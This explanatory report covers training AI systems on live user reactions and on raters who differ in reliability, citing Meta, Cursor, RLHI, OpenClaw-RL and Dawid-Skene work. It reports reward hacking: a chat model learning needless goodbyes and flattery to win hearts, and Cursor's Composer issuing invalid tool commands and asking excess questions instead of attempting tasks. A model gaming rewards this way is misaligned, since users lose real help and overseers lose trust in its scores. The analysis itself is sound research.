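In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million replies and the baseline about 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the baseline is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate version. Both intervals should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

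The rate of hearts rose by only 0.028 percentage points, which does not show that more people would keep using the chatbot. Even if hearts caused people to stay, with an effect as large as the earlier analysis implies, this increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score comes from the reward model trained on experts' preferences, so the 16% drop means that the replies moved away from those preferences. Users may not have noticed the same loss. But a preference for warmth can teach a model to flatter people. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for this reason.

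The goodbyes were a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users often sent a heart as they left. Training on hearts therefore taught the models to say goodbye. Both versions trained this way ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, but they did not test this.

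### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor used live training on a more complicated system, its coding agent Composer, which edits files and runs commands. Coding agents usually train in simulated environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) argues that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Cursor therefore trained Composer on real users' reactions.

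In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, runs its tests and releases the new version if they show no significant drop in performance. The process takes about five hours. The signal is noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

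Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%. It doesn't give the number of users or any margins of error, or specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Some of the drop in dissatisfied replies could come from the faster responses, since people may complain less when they wait less.

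In the first reward hack, Composer learned to issue invalid tool commands, such as a broken command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command, which gave those examples an effective reward of 0. If a hard task had an expected reward of −0.4, issuing an invalid command was therefore better than attempting the task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and giving them a negative reward.

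The second hack was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too many. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised.

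In both cases, Composer could avoid a bad score by not attempting the task. Tab's reward is designed to allow this, since showing no suggestion earns 0 and is often the best choice. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug needs an attempt or a useful question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But both hacks occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and Cursor discovered the second through monitoring. At Meta, the version with the most needless goodbyes also got the most hearts.

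### Turning a reply into a better answer

Users give more information when they write "add some figures" than when they leave a heart, because the comment describes a better answer. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two ways to use conversations with such comments, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

The first method uses the user's follow-up to improve the answer before it:

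1. A language model finds follow-ups that contain feedback.
2. The model being trained rewrites its earlier answer in light of the feedback.
3. A reward model scores both versions, and the software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. A further filter removes other low-quality examples.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

The second method covers requests without a follow-up. A language model uses each user's past conversations to write a short description of their preferences, called a persona. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them, taking the persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair for DPO. The first method also includes the persona in its training examples.

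They started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on later conversations with 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each answer was better than ChatGPT's original one, first overall and then by how well it suited the user:

| Training | Wins overall | Wins on personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| Rewrites made without the old answer or the feedback | 46.3% | 52.5% |
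| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 54.6% |
| Rewards without a persona | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| Rewards with a persona | 51.3% | 61.0% |

Rewrites guided by feedback raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, and rewrites made without it raised the rate by 13.8, so most of the gain did not depend on feedback. Personas mainly improved personalisation. When the model also had a persona in its prompt while answering, the guided version had an overall win rate of 54.9%. On two standard tests of following instructions, which involve no particular user, both methods were within about a point of the corresponding baselines on the main scores.

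In a small trial, ten people each judged 50 pairs of answers and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama model in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. They judged replies to other people's requests, so they could only estimate what those users would have liked.

Filtering mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Guided rewrites improved the score in the user-based test by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 points without it. Users' messages included low-quality prompts, harmful requests and feedback that contradicted their earlier requests. But the filter depends on how a reward model scores answers, so it may also remove feedback from people with unusual tastes.

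The WildChat users had also been replying to ChatGPT, so Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. As a result, the feedback didn't always apply to the answer the model learned to improve, whereas in live use it would. The researchers did not run the continuous cycle that Cursor uses, although they expect it to bring larger gains.

They also tested feedback on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The software took the location of the mistake from human annotations, so the simulated users always had expert knowledge of where the error was, which many real users asking for help with a proof would lack.

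### Turning a reply into a score and a hint

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, while people use it. It uses the user's reply to adjust the probability of each token in the agent's previous answer, rather than giving the model a complete rewritten answer to learn from.

After each user reply, a judge model votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the judge decides that the reply explains what the agent should have done, such as checking a file first, it also writes this as a short hint. A reply like "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score.

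The software adds the hint to the original request and computes how likely the same model would now be to produce each token of its answer. The model with the hint serves as a teacher for the model without it. For each of the four tokens the model was most likely to write at a given point, the training signal is

weight × log(probability with the hint ÷ probability without it)

The weight is the token's share of the four tokens' total probability, and the software limits the logarithm to between −1 and 1. Suppose the user dislikes bold text, and the model gives the opening bold marker a probability of 40% without the hint and 10% with it. The logarithm is −1.39, which the software limits to −1. If the four tokens have a total probability of 80%, the weight is 0.5 and the signal is −0.5. A plain word whose probability rises from 20% to 40% with the hint gets a signal of 0.25 × 0.69, or about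 +0.17. Training then makes the bold marker less likely and the plain word more likely, even when the prompt contains no hint.

A vague hint can shift the probabilities in unhelpful ways, so the judge writes several hints and the software picks the one under which the most likely tokens overlap most with the model's own. With a larger model, this selection reduced the sessions needed from 16.1 to about 12.5. Randomly chosen hints did no better than scores alone, which took 15.8 sessions.

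Wang and colleagues tested the system with simulated users in three roles. A student wanted homework answers that did not look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated this preference in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first reply satisfied the preference three times in a row. Mem0 and another memory system, Cognee, served as baselines:

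| Method | Sessions needed when the three users share a model | Sessions needed with a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked best because every reply can produce a score, while hints are rarer but more specific. With a separate model for each user, though, training was no faster on average than keeping notes, and for the student it was slower. Training did better than notes only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because the three preferences are related. Conflicting preferences could instead interfere with one another.

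The tests of success were also simple. The teaching assistant accepted any reply of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". The results show that the method can teach a style within a few sessions but provide little evidence about whether the homework or the grading was correct.

According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor uses a similar technique in a commercial product, but writes its own hints for specific faults instead of taking them from users. For example, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools, and training changes the probabilities only for that step. This helps with long tasks, where one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward.

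### When people thank the agent for a failure

All of these methods depend on reading reactions correctly, but people often react politely when a system fails. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated what happens when a model trains on such reactions every night. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, each attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge then selected the attempts to learn from, and overnight, software trained a small set of added weights to repeat them. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, called "lives", some of which lasted a simulated year.

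Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent's average score on separate test tasks started at about 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the average was 55 after one week and 27 after two. In another experiment, the model also had access to the user's reaction when it judged itself, and its average score after a year was 5.

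Kongsilp then tried a separate judge that received the user's request, words and next action, but not what the agent had done. Its weights stayed fixed, so training the agent could not make the judge more lenient. The second version of this judge failed badly with simulated users who were sometimes polite or vague. In three of five lives, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night.

In one of those lives, a shopper asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying before leaving. The judge gave this the top score, so the agent trained on a failed attempt as if it were a good one. In each of the three lives, the agent trained on between one and three such failures on the first night, and performance collapsed because it stopped buying things. In the successful lives, the agent mostly learned to complete a purchase,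 and the products it bought matched the requests no better than before.

The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and gave a score only if it was. It scored 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth learned from a single polite farewell on the first night and fell to 0. But clear approval was rare, so the agents learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22 for reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

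Another experiment used τ²-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and orders for simulated customers. The customers cannot see the company's database, so they may sincerely thank the agent after it makes the wrong change. The judge recognized their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved had failed.

A weak agent makes this problem worse. Before training, the judge approved 50% of successful attempts at the retail tasks and only 6% of failed ones. If the agent completed 10 of 100 tasks, the judge would approve 5 successes and about 5.4 failures. More than half of the attempts the agent learned from would be failures, even though the judge is far more likely to approve a success.

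The larger model's success rate on all the τ²-bench tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It also fell, to 13%, when the judge knew the true outcome, possibly because about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks. Each group had only three lives, and the gap between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. The smaller model's success rate fell less when it learned from customers' reactions than when it learned from true outcomes. The experiment shows that most of the approved attempts were failures, but it is less clear how much harm they did.

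Kongsilp also compared 97 two-week lives in WebShop. Lives with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean they always did. This is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Excluding the lives whose judge knew the outcome weakens the correlation to −0.61.

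The first night gives better evidence, since all the lives started at about the same level. Among 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended with a score below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

Kongsilp, the study's only author, used very small models and simulated users, and designed some of those users. The third judge's instructions also included an example almost identical to the farewell that had misled the second judge, so its success in WebShop was not an independent test. Larger models may judge themselves better, and real people may be less polite. Even so, a judge can't learn from a reaction the user didn't have. The tenant, for example, would thank her assistant as readily for a wrong deadline as for the right one.

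Kongsilp therefore recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and combining reactions with verified outcomes where those exist. People's later actions, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, may also help. Echo similarly uses the code that programmers finally kept. But these actions may come weeks later, and by then the agent may have repeated the mistake many times.

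### Where the training happens

The simplest arrangement is for the company to collect everyone's interactions on its own servers, as Meta and Cursor do. Pooling gives the company enough data to learn from a reaction that follows only one message in a thousand, and engineers can inspect examples when something goes wrong. But the records may contain private conversations, a firm's code, or details about people who never used the product, such as the tenant's landlord.

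People may also agree to one use of their data without expecting the next. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, and the training data included trillions of tokens that recorded how developers work with Cursor's agents. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) confirms that SpaceX has acquired Cursor. Consent would be more meaningful if it covered such changes, and if users could refuse to have their data used for training without losing the product. If a person later withdraws consent, a company can delete their records, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from them.

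A personal agent doesn't necessarily keep data private. In OpenClaw-RL, the agent's software can run on the user's own computer, but it sends the interactions to a server that hosts and trains the model. Whoever runs that server could read them. A shared model also carries what it learned from one user into its answers to others.

Training on the device keeps the interactions there. Kongsilp's whole system ran on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a night's training in WebShop took one to four minutes. That is practical for a good desktop computer but still demanding for a phone. The user can also delete the added weights to return to the original model. But each model learns from only one person's reactions, which may provide a couple of useful lessons a day, and no engineer is watching to notice if it starts learning from failures.

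Federated learning is a compromise in which devices share changes to the model instead of conversations. A server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. Changes from devices with more examples usually count for more. If training on 10 examples raises a weight by 0.3 on one phone and training on 30 examples lowers it by 0.1 on another, the weighted average change is (10 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.1) ÷ 40 = 0.

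In federated learning, each device trains the model on its user's messages and sends only the resulting update to a server, so many people can improve one model while their messages stay on their devices. But someone who sees a single device's update can sometimes work out part of what the messages said. Developers can reduce this risk by combining the updates before the server can read any of them, and by adding random noise, though the noise makes learning less accurate. These protections also make mistakes harder to trace. If an assistant started saying goodbye too early, the company could measure this in the finished model, but it couldn't read the conversations that had taught it to. Users would still need to agree to take part, because their reactions would change a model that other people use.

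## Weighing teachers who differ in reliability

An agent that learns from many people will get conflicting answers. Some conflicts arise because people want different things, and measuring people's skill can't settle those. But other conflicts are over questions that have a right answer, such as the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit. If two people give different deadlines, at least one is wrong, and the agent has to estimate whom to believe.

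### Why a majority can be wrong

Suppose one teacher, who is right 90% of the time, says A, and two teachers who are each right 60% of the time say B. A majority vote picks B, but A is four times as likely to be right if the teachers err independently and A and B were equally likely beforehand. The chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when A is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when B is right. Over many questions, the majority of these three teachers would be right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to listen to the best teacher alone.

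When there are two possible answers, the best weight for a teacher's vote is

log(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is how often she is right. This gives 2.20 for the first teacher and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six of them to outvote her. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of what he says is more likely to be true.

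### Learning reliability without an answer key

Developers seldom know p. If they had the right answers they could score the teachers, and if they knew how good the teachers were they could work out the right answers, but they start with neither. Dawid and Skene published a way around this in 1979. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two unknowns:

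1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each teacher's accuracy as the average probability that her answers were right (the maximisation step).
3. Use these accuracies to recompute the probability of each answer (the expectation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the example below, three raters say which of two replies, A or B, states the law correctly. For simplicity, each rater has a single accuracy, and A and B are equally likely to be correct before the raters answer.

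| Questions | Maya | Tom | Lena | Majority | Chance the majority is right, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | A | A | A | 98% | 96% |
| 4–6 | B | B | A | B | 90% | 90% |
| 7–9 | A | B | A | A | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | B | A | A | A | 38% | 25% |

Maya agrees with the majority on nine of the ten questions, and Tom and Lena on seven each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 90%, 70% and 70%. On question 10, Tom and Lena outvote Maya, but the odds in favour of her answer are now (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 1.7 to 1, which gives it a probability of 62%.

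In the second round, Tom gets credit of 0.98 for each of questions 1 to 3, 0.90 for each of questions 4 to 6, 0.10 for each of questions 7 to 9, and 0.38 for question 10. His average and Lena's both fall to 63%, while Maya's stays at about 90%. The odds in favour of Maya's answer to question 10 rise to 2.9 to 1, or 75%. Further rounds would slowly push the estimate of her accuracy towards 100%, but ten questions are too few to justify that.

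The full model replaces the single accuracy with a table for each teacher, called a confusion matrix. Its entry C(t, k) is the probability that the teacher answers k when the right answer is t. The expectation step becomes

P(t is right) is proportional to π(t) × C₁(t, first teacher's answer) × C₂(t, second teacher's answer) × …

where π(t) is how often t is right overall. This exposes a rater who always picks the first reply. If the first reply is better 80% of the time, he is right 80% of the time, but his answer is equally probable whichever reply is better, so it cancels out of the formula.

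Agreement alone can't distinguish a group that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. Starting from the majority answer means assuming that most teachers do better than chance. The basic model also leaves out how hard each question is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which sets the chance of a right answer at 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−ability × ease)), so even a skilled teacher is close to guessing on a very hard question.

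### Test questions and what they cost

A developer can anchor these estimates by mixing in questions whose answers she already knows. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 such items to set the starting values for Dawid-Skene, although its two teachers were language models rather than people.

A few test questions per person give only a rough estimate of that person's accuracy. Someone who gets 16 out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, give or take about 18 percentage points. With 100 test questions the margin falls to about 8 points, but the developer has paid for 100 answers that teach the agent nothing new.

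Discarding bad raters costs money too. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to judge how people use the word "they", and had to disregard 23 of them. That raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100. They were 80.8% accurate, compared with 68.5% for the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, but the student pilot was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

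The choice of test questions also matters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) drew four test questions from items on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed. Such questions can catch people who aren't paying attention, but they don't show who can handle a hard case.

### A reliability for each teacher in the reward model

The same idea carries over to comparisons. Instead of one β for everybody, each teacher j gets her own:

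P(teacher j prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β_j × (r_A − r_B)))

The developer fits the β values together with the reward model. Each choice moves the two scores in proportion to β_j × (1 − P), so a teacher with a β near zero hardly affects those scores. The method still assumes that all the teachers are trying to report the same underlying reward.

As with a single teacher, the choices determine only the product of β and the gap in reward. If one teacher picks A over B 88% of the time and another does 73% of the time, that product is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A reward gap of 1 with β values of 2 and 1 predicts exactly the same choices as a gap of 2 with β values of 1 and 0.5. The developer therefore has to fix the scale by assumption, for instance by setting the average β to 1. The assumed scale affects later training, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the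 best policy as halving the penalty λ for moving away from the starting model.

Even the ratio of two teachers' reliabilities is meaningful only if they judge the same pairs or the reward model can put different pairs on one scale. Otherwise, a teacher who is given pairs with nearly equal options will look careless.

A single β may also be too simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it stays fixed across all contexts, but a housing lawyer may be much more reliable on deposits than on recipes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether raters' demographic, psychological and behavioural traits could predict how inconsistent they would be, and found almost no predictive power. In one of its two datasets, inconsistency varied more between topics than between people.

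*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds Dawid-Skene into preference training. The method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater over three possible answers (A, B or a tie), drops pairs whose most likely true answer is a tie, and trains on the rest with DPO or a similar method. Pairs on which reliable raters agree get more weight, but only moderately more, since the paper's formula gives an evenly split pair 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

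On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, this method raised a Llama model's win rate from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 42.5%. Results varied with the model and training method. The same change lowered a Qwen model's win rate on the test from 78.2% to 77.1%.

It is less clear that the gain came from knowing who was reliable. The method classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so it also removed many contested examples. Removing the pairs that raters said they were least confident about produced about half of the gain, bringing the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each answer, so Huang and colleagues used an answer's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater.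 Win rates mostly improved there too, though answers in the same position may have come from different people.

They also found that the raters with the lowest scores had mostly judged very few pairs. A common remedy is to pull each person's estimate towards the average, and to pull harder when there is less data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for raters who score answers from 0 to 100. Each rater gets a slope and an offset that translate the reward model's score into her own scale, and each estimate gets the weight

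τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose a rater seems to score 20 points below average, and τ² is 100. If she has given few ratings and V is 300, the weight is 0.25 and the software treats her as 5 points harsh. With more ratings and a V of 25, the weight is 0.8 and the correction is 16 points.

Among 1,394 raters in a public dataset called PRISM, this method cut the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. Separate estimates for each rater, without the pull towards the average, already cut it to 23.7. The method did not improve predictions of which of two answers a rater would prefer, because changing the scale of a rater's scores doesn't change their order. It corrects for harsh scoring but not for mistaken judgments.

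### Choosing whom to ask

If a developer knows how reliable a teacher is, they can decide whether her answer is worth its price. Under the information formula used earlier for comparisons, a yes-or-no answer from a teacher who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one from a teacher who is right 60% of the time provides 0.029 bits. One answer from the first teacher is worth about 18 from the second, so the first is the better buy even if she charges ten times as much per answer.

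In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) let the agent make this decision as it works. Each teacher has a β and a price. At every step the agent either acts, and earns a reward it can't see, or pays a teacher to compare two outcomes. It keeps a probability for each possible reward function and simulates several steps ahead to estimate whether the answer would increase its later rewards by more than the teacher's price. The agent chooses when to ask and which teacher to ask, but it picks the question at random, unlike in Donmez and Carbonell's proposal.

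The most reliable teacher isn't always the most useful. A teacher with a very high β picks the better outcome every time, whether it is slightly or far better. A teacher with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 92% of the time when the gap is 5, so the agent can estimate the gap from how often she errs. The agent needs this information for choices such as one between a certain moderate benefit and a small chance of a large one.

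Freedman and colleagues simulated a system that recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Across 20 versions of the task, their method earned the most reward and learned the most accurate scores. However, the alternatives that collected all their feedback first were weak comparisons, because they always asked the professor with a β of 0.01, who would be right only 52% of the time even when comparing the best kind of paper with the worst. A fairer comparison is a version of the same planning method that could decide when to ask but was assigned a professor at random. It typically failed to identify the best conference.

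In a second simulation, the agent had to find the better of two vaccines. Its "teachers" were a symptom survey and two kinds of COVID-19 test, with realistic prices. The agent found the better vaccine with few tests. A strategy that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it saved the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine was better.

To estimate β, Freedman and colleagues compare teachers' choices on the same pair. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a competent teacher from a useless one, but not to rank two similar teachers. They also warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background, so the agent might stop asking some groups of people.

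### When teachers share their mistakes

Dawid-Skene assumes that, for a given right answer, teachers make mistakes independently of one another. In practice, teachers can make the same mistakes because they read the same websites and follow the same instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that working conditions can shift a rater's judgments during a session, and that these shifts may be correlated between raters.

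If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is only as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 answers are worth about 20, and 100 answers are already worth about 17. The limit is 1 ÷ ρ, so a million answers would still be worth only 20. A developer in this position gains far more from finding teachers with different sources of information than from hiring more of the same.

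Treating correlated answers as independent leads to false confidence, as when several people repeat what they read in one person's post. Dawid-Skene makes this worse because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, and people who copy one another always agree.

### When teachers influence one another

People also copy each other directly. In the experiments behind *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six people guessed a quantity such as a proportion three times, and could be influenced by the others between rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third.

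Individuals can become more accurate by moving towards each other's estimates without the group's average improving. If the right answer is 50 and two people guess 40 and 60, both improve by moving closer together, but their average was already right. If the group starts out biased, its members move towards the wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that their estimates then cluster more tightly around that value, which looks like agreement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on both how centralised the network is and what people believed at first. An agent that can't observe either has another reason to ask each person separately.

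The agent itself may be the most influential member of the network. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad. It was slightly more accurate than the people (66% compared with 63%), but its bias toward "sad" was about five times as large.

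The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it called every set sad, since that was the best available prediction. Noise from unreliable teachers therefore doesn't simply average out if they all lean slightly the same way.

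New participants then did the task, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. They said "sad" 49.9% of the time before the interaction, 56.3% during it, and 61.4% in its last block. The researchers counted only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer on each set. A parallel group that saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The researchers did not train a second network on the newly biased answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bias would grow if the cycle continued. But a company that trains on its own users' reactions is, like this experiment, collecting answers from people who have already been exposed to its model's answers.

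### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some raters use a language model to do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) did so when summarising text. Newer estimates depend heavily on the platform and on how researchers measure language model use.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes, tab switches and pasted text while 250 people completed a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They found signs of language model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They could not be certain who had used a model, and their counts included people who used one only to polish their own wording. Asking participants not to use AI reduced the figure on Prolific to zero. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but made the data worse.

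*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific. Among 928 participants between May and July 2025, about 9% submitted text that, judging by their keystrokes, they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. In a study that Stanford GSB describes, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a language model for some of their survey work. This figure should be higher because the question covers a person's whole history on the platform rather than a single response.

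The lowest figure comes from a preprint that Prolific funded. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the preprint flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. But it looked for software that completes a survey by itself, not people who paste in a chatbot's answer, and outside researchers can't check the detection tool.

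These studies all concern surveys or written answers. None measured how often raters delegate a choice between two replies, which takes one click and leaves no pasted text.

Ordinary quality checks may not catch raters who delegate to a chatbot, and could even favor them. Language models pass typical attention checks, and the participants flagged in the keystroke study outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Delegation also makes raters' errors correlated. If 30 of 100 raters paste in the same chatbot's answer, the whole panel provides only about as much information as 10 independent raters. Dawid-Skene would probably rate those 30 as the most reliable because they never disagree with one another. An agent trained on their choices would be learning from another AI system.

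### Experts who look careless

Maya could overrule Tom and Lena on question 10 only because she had agreed with the majority on the other nine. Suppose instead that the law has recently changed and only she knows. The three agree on six questions, but on the four that concern the new rule, Tom and Lena both give the old answer. The first round puts her accuracy at 60% and theirs at 100%, and later rounds don't change those figures, so the method rates the best-informed rater as the least accurate.

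All methods that learn reliability from agreement have this weakness, as does using a separate β for each teacher. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether developers should remove raters who give too many unexpected responses. Doing so may remove the people whose answers they most need. Test questions chosen for high agreement won't protect Maya either, because they leave out the questions that she gets right and the others get wrong.

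Careless people who have to write down a deadline will give many different numbers, so if several dissenters write "14 days", they probably have a common reason. That reason could be the new statute, an outdated website, the same chatbot or a plan to mislead the agent. Before lowering the dissenters' weight, the developer can ask them for their source and check it.

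## Learning from people who want different things

Suppose the tenant's assistant can answer her question in three ways, all with the correct deadline of 14 days. Answer A gives only the deadline, answer B adds the statute, and answer C adds the statute and a draft letter. From best to worst, 60% of the assistant's users rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody has made a mistake, so estimating who is reliable won't resolve their disagreement. The developer has to decide whose wishes the assistant should follow.

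### Telling disagreement from error

A 60–40 split between A and B doesn't show whether 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or everyone picks A 60% of the time. The developer can find out by asking the same people again. In the first case they all repeat their choice, and in the second only 52% do (0.6² + 0.4²).

Someone who believes the deadline is 30 days will say so every time, so consistency doesn't prove that people merely want different things. A second check is to give people the relevant facts. Reading the statute should remove most disagreement about the deadline, but not about the length of the answer.

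### What one reward model does with the split

If the developer compares every pair equally often and fits a single Bradley-Terry reward model to the choices, the model gives the scores in the table below. A's score is set to 0 because only the gaps between scores matter.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
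| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. The model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Training stops once each answer's predicted total number of wins matches its actual total. Because each pair of answers is compared equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. B has the most wins because it always beats C.

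Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. A would also come first if the developer compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. So the choice of which pairs to show people can determine which group's preference wins.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result. Given unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a flexible enough model, preference learning ranks answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the model, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other head-to-head, as A does here.

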